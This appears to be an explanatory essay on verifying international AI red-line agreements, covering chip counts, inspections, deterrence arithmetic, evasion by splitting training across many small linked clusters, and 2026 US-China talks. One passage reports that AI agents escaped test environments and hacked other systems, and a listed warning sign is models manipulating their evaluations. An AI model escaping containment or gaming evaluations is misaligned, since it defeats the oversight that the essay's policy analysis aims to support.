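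When scientists stop publishing, it can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. If a country's best AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that might deserve the same attention, though companies already keep much of their research secret.

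A state may be reluctant to act on intelligence if doing so would expose the source, as with challenge inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, adds that neither side can count on its spies to succeed every year. Agreements can protect observation from a distance. US arms treaties with the Soviet Union from SALT I onwards, and later New START with Russia, barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification.

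Inspectors can visit a suspicious building to check whether it houses undeclared AI development, but visiting buildings at random would rarely find any. The US–China treaty draft described earlier would allow 20 surprise visits a year in each country. If one of 1,000 candidate buildings held the hidden chips, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. Spreading the chips over 20 of the buildings would make each site harder to detect, but it would raise the chance of finding at least one through random visits to about 33%.

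The number of candidate sites depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 MW within a few years, but not every one above 0.1 MW. The larger count also leaves out buildings not labelled as data centres.

Inspectors also need to search declared sites for hidden rooms. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their design documents, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. They also suggest looking for purchases and declared work that make no sense, for example if an AI company claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

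*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also recommends using several methods together. This works well for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which satellites, chip records and informants could all expose. Satellites and power records are almost no help in finding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves only chip records and informants.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. They could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake using seismographs, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. By early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the Americans were asking for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

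Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismology. If one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year had been a secret test, three random visits would have had a 3% chance of finding it and seven a 7% chance. The number of visits mattered less than who could choose which tremors to inspect and what inspectors could do when they arrived. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the Soviet government had reason to fear that inspectors would spy.

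The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, did not cover underground tests, and both countries went on to carry out hundreds of them. An AI treaty could similarly cover only training runs that other states can detect from a distance, perhaps those above 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments might accept such a treaty quickly, but smaller dangerous projects would continue.

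Daley considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor them, with no cap on what they train. Inspectors would not have to show that a hidden model was dangerous, because a large undeclared run would itself be a violation. Daley also warns that better detection can make a deal harder to reach, because tools that are better at finding violations are also better at uncovering secrets unrelated to the treaty.

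### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. In practice they went only where Iraq had declared such material. In the 1980s Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that the inspectors were visiting.

Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme came to light after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council imposed much tougher inspections. A defector described large magnets for separating uranium, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Foreign analysts had not expected anyone to revive it. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

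In 1997 the IAEA's board approved stronger rules, known as the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have brought into force. These states must report more, including some research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which may remain for years.

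An AI version could require states to report chip factories, chip imports and plans for large data centres, and to open any building on a declared site at a day's notice. A day would be long enough for a crew to truck away a small cluster of 40 servers, but not the 4,000 servers of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Once the chips were gone and the drives wiped, the empty room and its cooling equipment would prove very little, because computing leaves no residue like uranium dust.

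Inspections can also fail to clear a state that has no hidden programme, as later happened in Iraq. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme by 2003, but it had obstructed UN inspectors for years. The Oxford report attributes the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose the regime's security apparatus to foreign attack. American officials treated it as a sign of hidden weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. A military laboratory that was complying with an AI treaty might refuse inspectors for the same reason, so the treaty would need some way for it to show compliance without giving them full access.

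### What physical access can replace

The Oxford report is fairly optimistic about verification. It has three main findings:

- States could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Rules for the development and use of AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort.
- Detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, face severe technical and political barriers.
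- Research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

The researchers reached these findings under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss, better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and future treaties may have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under all four should also work in easier conditions.

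The optimism applies mainly to data centres that inspectors know about. For other data centres, the Oxford report relies on intelligence and on the finite supply of chips. The more chips a state can account for, the less it can do in secret. This reasoning is sound as long as nobody is making chips secretly, but the count has to be nearly complete, as the arithmetic above shows.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology and think most of it needs years of development. They are hopeful mainly because they think people with enough access can often do the same work.

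| Technology that is not ready | What access allows instead |
|---|---|
| Chips that securely report their location | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras |
| Secure automatic checks on how a developer trains a model | Inspectors read the code |
| Software that reliably recognises forbidden training | Inspectors limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users but not train a large model together |

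Verification could therefore begin soon in a country willing to let foreign inspectors count its chips or read its companies' code. But inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared sites, because they cannot ask to enter a building they do not know exists.

### What a count of chips misses

**More efficient algorithms.** If compute needs fall threefold each year, as mentioned earlier, training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Together, these trends cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year, so a model that takes 45 MW to train now would take about 9 MW next year and 0.4 MW in three years. Satellites would easily find the site needed to train such a model today, but the site needed could be almost invisible to them before a treaty was fully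 in force.

This undermines every red line on dangerous abilities, including help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and self-replication. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but would then have to monitor more and more sites. They could also restrict research into better algorithms, but that is even harder to detect than training. More hopefully, the monitored projects benefit from the same progress and have far more chips, so they could stay ahead and help to build defences. This would help less against weapons, where one successful attack may be enough.

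To hide a large training run, a state could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Scher and Thiergart think that even a 30% increase in cost would not deter a government from doing this. A treaty draft from their institute, MIRI, would require states to register clusters of more than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how an evader could get around this rule by linking thousands of smaller clusters over the internet and, if inspectors found one, denying that it was part of a larger operation.

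MIRI proposes covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it highly unlikely to stay secret. This argument is persuasive for frontier training but much less so for training near the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, so 20 such clusters could reach the limit if they worked together perfectly. If slow connections made them five times less efficient, a state would still need only about 100 clusters, each in a small room.

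**Further training of existing models.** A state can download a capable model and train it further on virology or hacking. An extra 10²³ FLOP takes 32 H100s about 90 days and draws 45 kilowatts, which hardly any outside observer would notice. This mainly affects the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, but also those on model behaviour, because further training can remove a model's safeguards. The main countermeasure is to test what models could do after such training before anyone publishes their weights.

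**Published or stolen weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train it. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick or in the memory of three H100s. Once the weights are out, counting chips cannot enforce a red line on the model's abilities or on how people use it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of powerful models in a few very secure data centres and monitoring their use there. They warn that this may be the only chance to do so. For weights that are already public, governments can only prepare for misuse, for example by fixing software flaws faster.

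**Research done by AI.** The red line on self-improvement is the most vulnerable to secret violations. Automated research involves fewer people who could become whistleblowers, and AI agents may find more efficient algorithms, which would make a secret project smaller. The agents need chips to run on, so a large automated laboratory would leave some of the same traces as a training run, and inspectors could use AI to search for them. But Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design checks now that would withstand superintelligent systems, which might find new ways to make chips. This is a strong reason to put checks in place before such systems exist.

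**Military programmes.** A military can hide AI development by guarding the site, keeping out aircraft and threatening anyone who talks. Hidden military AI training could cross the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks. The limits on autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear launches barely depend on compute, so a small programme could break either. According to the Oxford report, states can verify rules on AI weapons only to a very limited degree today, and could do so only somewhat better after five years of serious work.

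It has a more promising idea for military data centres, though this still needs research. Inspectors would check and seal a container full of chips, and the army would then take it to a secret location while sealed devices kept reporting what the chips were doing. The inspectors would know how the chips were used without learning their location, which an enemy could use to bomb them. This method would cover only the containers the army had shown the inspectors, so they would still need a nearly complete count of the country's chips.

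## Why states would join, and what happens when a red line is crossed

A government that could hide a forbidden training run still has to decide whether the run is worth the risk. Suppose that cheating gains it G if nobody finds out and costs it L if somebody does, and count keeping the agreement as zero. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average result of cheating is:

(1 − *p*)G − *p*L

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which happens when:

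*p* > G / (G + L)

If a state's gain from an undetected violation (G) is 3 and its loss if caught (L) is 1, the chance of detection has to exceed 75% to deter it. If L rises to 9, anything above 25% is enough. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection. This matters most for small training runs, which satellites and power records are unlikely to reveal.

The formula assumes that other states always respond to a violation they detect. If they respond only half the time, and the cheating state otherwise keeps its gain, the required chance of detection doubles. The formula also assumes that a complying state loses nothing when its rival cheats. A government that thinks its rival is probably cheating has less reason to comply, because it expects to fall behind.

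| Situation, with G = 3 and L = 9 | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| Others always respond, and the rival complies | 25% |
| Others respond to only half of the violations they detect | 50% |
| The rival has a 50% chance of cheating, which would cost a state that complies 6 | 50% |
| Both problems at once | 100% |

In the last case, no inspection system is good enough. Inspections help by making a government more likely to be caught cheating and by reassuring it that its rival is complying.

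No government knows its own G. A government that expects AI to give it lasting military dominance might put G at 90. With L at 9, it would cheat unless the chance of detection were above 91%. A government that expects to lose control of the forbidden model has little or nothing to gain and would not need the threat of a penalty to deter it. The same treaty could therefore deter one government but not another, depending on what each believes about the technology.

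### Catching a cheat in time

Inspectors must detect cheating, and other states must respond, before the cheating state's advantage becomes decisive, meaning that other states can no longer undo it. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding a hidden project. Over three years the chance is 27%, just above the 25% threshold in the example. But if the project gives a decisive advantage after one year, only the first year's 10% counts, and cheating is worth the risk.

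A hidden training run might take 90 days, and the state might need another 90 to put the model to use. If inspectors found the site on day 120, the other parties would have 60 days to respond. After an exile group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites, the Security Council took more than 1,500 days to impose its first sanctions. An AI agreement would therefore have to settle most of its responses in advance.

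It is uncertain whether AI offers a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is most plausible in automated research, where a better model helps build the next one and a lead of a few months could grow. If leads do not grow, late detection is still useful because the other parties can punish the cheat and catch up. For a red line on weapons, a violation must be detected before somebody uses the model to make a weapon.

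### What the other parties can do

| Response | Who can do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run or withdraw a model | The government of the developer's country | That government may be the one cheating, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Close markets to the developer or its country | Any state with customers there | The United States and China have huge markets at home |
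| Restrict chips | States that make chips or chipmaking machines | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Impose financial or trade sanctions | Any state, or the Security Council on behalf of all | Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and great powers can veto them in the council |
| Release the other parties from their limits | Each party | The red line may disappear |

The right response depends on who broke the rule. If a company crossed a red line without its government's knowledge, the government can stop the company and show inspectors that it has. Governments can act quickly, as the American government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. If the government ordered the violation, pressure has to come from outside the country.

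It also matters whether the violation was deliberate. A developer might exceed a compute limit by 5% because it miscounted. If every breach led to sanctions, developers would hide their mistakes, and inspectors would lose self-reports, their easiest source of information. An agreement could let a developer report and correct a small breach without penalty, and reserve severe responses for concealment.

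Another problem is that a threat loses its force once a government has carried it out, as with chip restrictions. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the loss of chips makes up 4 of the 9 points in L and China has already lost them, the remaining threat is worth 5 points, and the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 37.5%.

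The United States could restore the threat by selling China better chips while it complied and stopping the sales after a violation. This would become less effective as China built its own chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. But he also thought China was probably many years behind, in which case access to better American chips would still be worth a lot.

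If one state breaks the agreement, the others can be released from their limits without a new institution. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach can entitle other parties to suspend a treaty, particularly if the breach radically changes everyone's position. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty that banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and withdrew in 2019. Russia lost the benefit of American restraint, but no treaty then limited such missiles on either side. With AI, the equivalent would be two governments racing to build the systems they had agreed never to build. A partial release would be safer. The other parties might resume large training runs but keep the bans on AI that replicates itself or helps with biological weapons, because those bans protect each state whatever its rival does.

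### Agreeing when to brake

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that would not require the two governments to trust each other. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force. The pact would cover only dangers from which neither government benefits, such as systems that replicate autonomously, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm. It would leave out subjects on which agreement is unlikely, such as censorship, privacy and military use.

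Governments would not negotiate a permanent speed limit. They would agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps in development would slow or pause when the signs appeared. Wagman suggests five:

- AI systems rapidly take over more of AI research.
- Models make increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
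- A developer's use of computing power rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt practices that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

The brake would take effect when these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up. This resembles the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement, but Wagman also counts changes in how a company works, which might appear before any model passes a test.

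Wagman thinks that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". In the formula, this means raising *p* and L together until compliance is the better choice.

The proposal needs reliable evidence, and most of the warning signs are hard to see from outside. Satellites and meters might reveal a jump in computing power, but a rival government would need access to the developer's records to learn how much research the AI systems do or whether a model has tried to manipulate a test. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies. Wagman welcomes this but notes that it does not show either Washington or Beijing whether the other is complying.

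Somebody also has to decide when safeguards are failing to keep up, and a government whose companies are ahead will tend to think the safeguards are adequate. Fixed triggers, such as the first time a model completes the British test network The Last Ones, would leave less to argue about. The agreement would also need a rule for ending a pause, because otherwise a government might refuse to start one for fear that it would never end.

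### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a domestic version of several of these responses. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can:

1. demand documents and information from the company that provides a model;
2. evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code;
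3. ask the company to reduce a serious risk;
4. require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Suppose breaking a rule would earn such a company €2.4 billion, and it would lose this gain and pay the full fine if caught. The fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. Withdrawal from the EU's market could cost much more, so it is probably the stronger threat.

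These powers work because the Commission regulates companies that want to sell in Europe, and because courts can settle disputes. Neither condition would hold between the United States and China. The act also exempts military systems and models that companies develop only for research and have not yet put on the market. A model could cross several of the Beijing red lines without ever being released.

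A case may soon test that limit. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to TNW, some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such testing because of its research exemption. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over dangerous development than over dangerous products.

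### What Washington and Beijing agreed before Shenzhen

During President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the United States and China decided to hold talks on AI. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists run from Stanford University, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

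By July the United States and China were preparing for a second summit, in Washington. Asia Times (2026) expected it to focus on frontier model risks and intellectual property protection. Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Such suspicion makes compliance less attractive, as the calculation for a cheating rival shows.

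On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That probably made the talks easier, but it also left out one of the few things the United States could offer or withhold. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two countries also held an AI dialogue that month, which China's commerce ministry called the first under their economic and trade consultations.

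Trump ruled out anything more ambitious on the day of the summit, 24 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying this was China's position too. But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that President Xi urged safeguards at the same summit. Xi may have wanted general assurances rather than new rules, which would make the two positions closer than they sounded.

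Two days later both governments announced the results. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), described a new "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also described a channel for reporting incidents. China announced the same two steps, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to Wu, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

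The Chinese announcement used "artificial intelligence" where the American one used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The difference matters little in a dialogue but could matter in a treaty. A limit on superintelligence might apply only to systems far beyond human ability, while a limit on AI could apply to a model already on sale.

An incident channel could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not verify anything, because each side chooses which incidents to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

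In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing cooperation on AI as a possible result of the next meeting, in Shenzhen. On 10 November, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a first step towards common tests. But IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the talks the same day as technical-level exchanges with nothing to announce.

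### Whether the November dialogue took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether a separate session of the new dialogue took place that month. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention a dialogue session, the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods.

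The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, since Yonhap had interpreted the September fact sheet as referring to their November meeting. Officials may also have met privately, but neither government is known to have published a joint text, a testing protocol or a threshold for alerts.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement, but China's account does not support this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. Unless one of the governments publishes the guardrails, it seems best to assume the leaders agreed on no specific limits.

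The most concrete claim came on 20 November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes several versions of this commitment, including one that covers "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that applies only to launching a "major military operation". An autonomous drone that picked its own target in a skirmish would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one.

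"Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves a thousand targets at once. China's account of the meeting mentions no military agreement, and Bessent described no inspections. The Chinese government may have agreed in private or may understand the conversation differently.

If the agreement is real, it fits the calculation well. Bessent argued that it had "nothing to do with competition". Neither government gains much by letting AI launch a major operation without a human, so G is small and an unverified promise may hold. The same was true of the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. The two governments have announced no limit on offensive cyber capability, where G is larger.

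On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that some elements of the technology needed careful management. Xi sounded more cooperative, but the coordination he called for would not have obliged China to stop anything. By December the two governments had accepted talks and warnings and, according to Bessent, a general rule about military decisions, but neither had agreed to inspections of its companies.

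*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They had also signed a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, on 19 November. It promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The great powers were evidently willing to sign statements of principle that autumn, but not to accept checks on them, even for nuclear weapons.

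### The end-2026 deadline

Support for red lines has been stronger outside the two leading states. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for red lines but has no power to write rules for states. Leaders of twenty countries issued a call in September, and six governments signed the Paris declaration in November, but neither forbids anything.

Governments will not meet the Global Call's end-2026 deadline for an operational agreement. By 5 December there was no sign of the General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement that the Call's organisers had hoped would start negotiations. The September and November texts could lead to negotiations, but the governments that signed them have not announced any.

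### Objections to joining

Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times. Bessent regards that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A shared limit on capability would let Chinese developers catch up. If American developers were eight months ahead, they would have to stop when they reached the limit, and Chinese developers would match them in that capability eight months later.

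Advocates can reply that the leading country would keep its advantage in everything the agreement did not limit, and that a lead is worth little if the country cannot control its model or protect the weights from theft. The leading country also has more to bargain with before others catch up. These replies are convincing for self-replication and loss of control, which threaten the country that builds the system. They are weaker for cyberattacks, because a government might reasonably think a lead in cyber capabilities protects it.

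Other critics fear the opposite, that limits would lock in today's leaders. Large companies can afford safety cases and auditors more easily than new ones. Among states, the Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Wagman concedes it is fair to ask whether leading companies want to slow the race for competitive reasons, but thinks recent warnings and incidents make their concern harder to dismiss.

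Which of these fears is justified depends largely on the agreement's design. A cap on capability lets followers catch up to the cap, whereas an expensive licensing system helps those who can pay. Negotiators could set a compute threshold to exempt small developers and apply the same rules to the leaders' existing models. The exemption would work less well over time, since better algorithms let smaller developers build more dangerous models.

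Poorer states might take on obligations without gaining much influence over the rules. They would have to pass laws, train officials and file declarations, even if they had no frontier developers. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models could also take away free systems that their companies and universities rely on. The International Atomic Energy Agency reduces the administrative burden on states that have very little nuclear material, and about 100 states have such an arrangement. An AI body could likewise accept a short declaration from a country without large data centres. Replacing free models would be harder. A foreign supplier might offer cheap access to approved models, but the supplier or its government could cut it off.

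The remaining objection is that the body could become too powerful. Its staff would know where the world's large data centres were. If they could also stop training runs, a government or company that gained influence over them could hold back its rivals. Even honest officials might keep restrictions in place after the danger had passed, because they would be blamed for an accident but not for a medical discovery that the restrictions prevented.

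Dividing the body's powers would reduce this risk. Inspectors could establish the facts, member states could decide on penalties, and a court or panel could hear appeals. But each step takes time, and a decision might come after the cheating state's advantage had become decisive. One compromise would be 30-day emergency orders like those in the US–China treaty draft. The members would then have to choose between a few weeks of unnecessary delay and the risk of acting too late.
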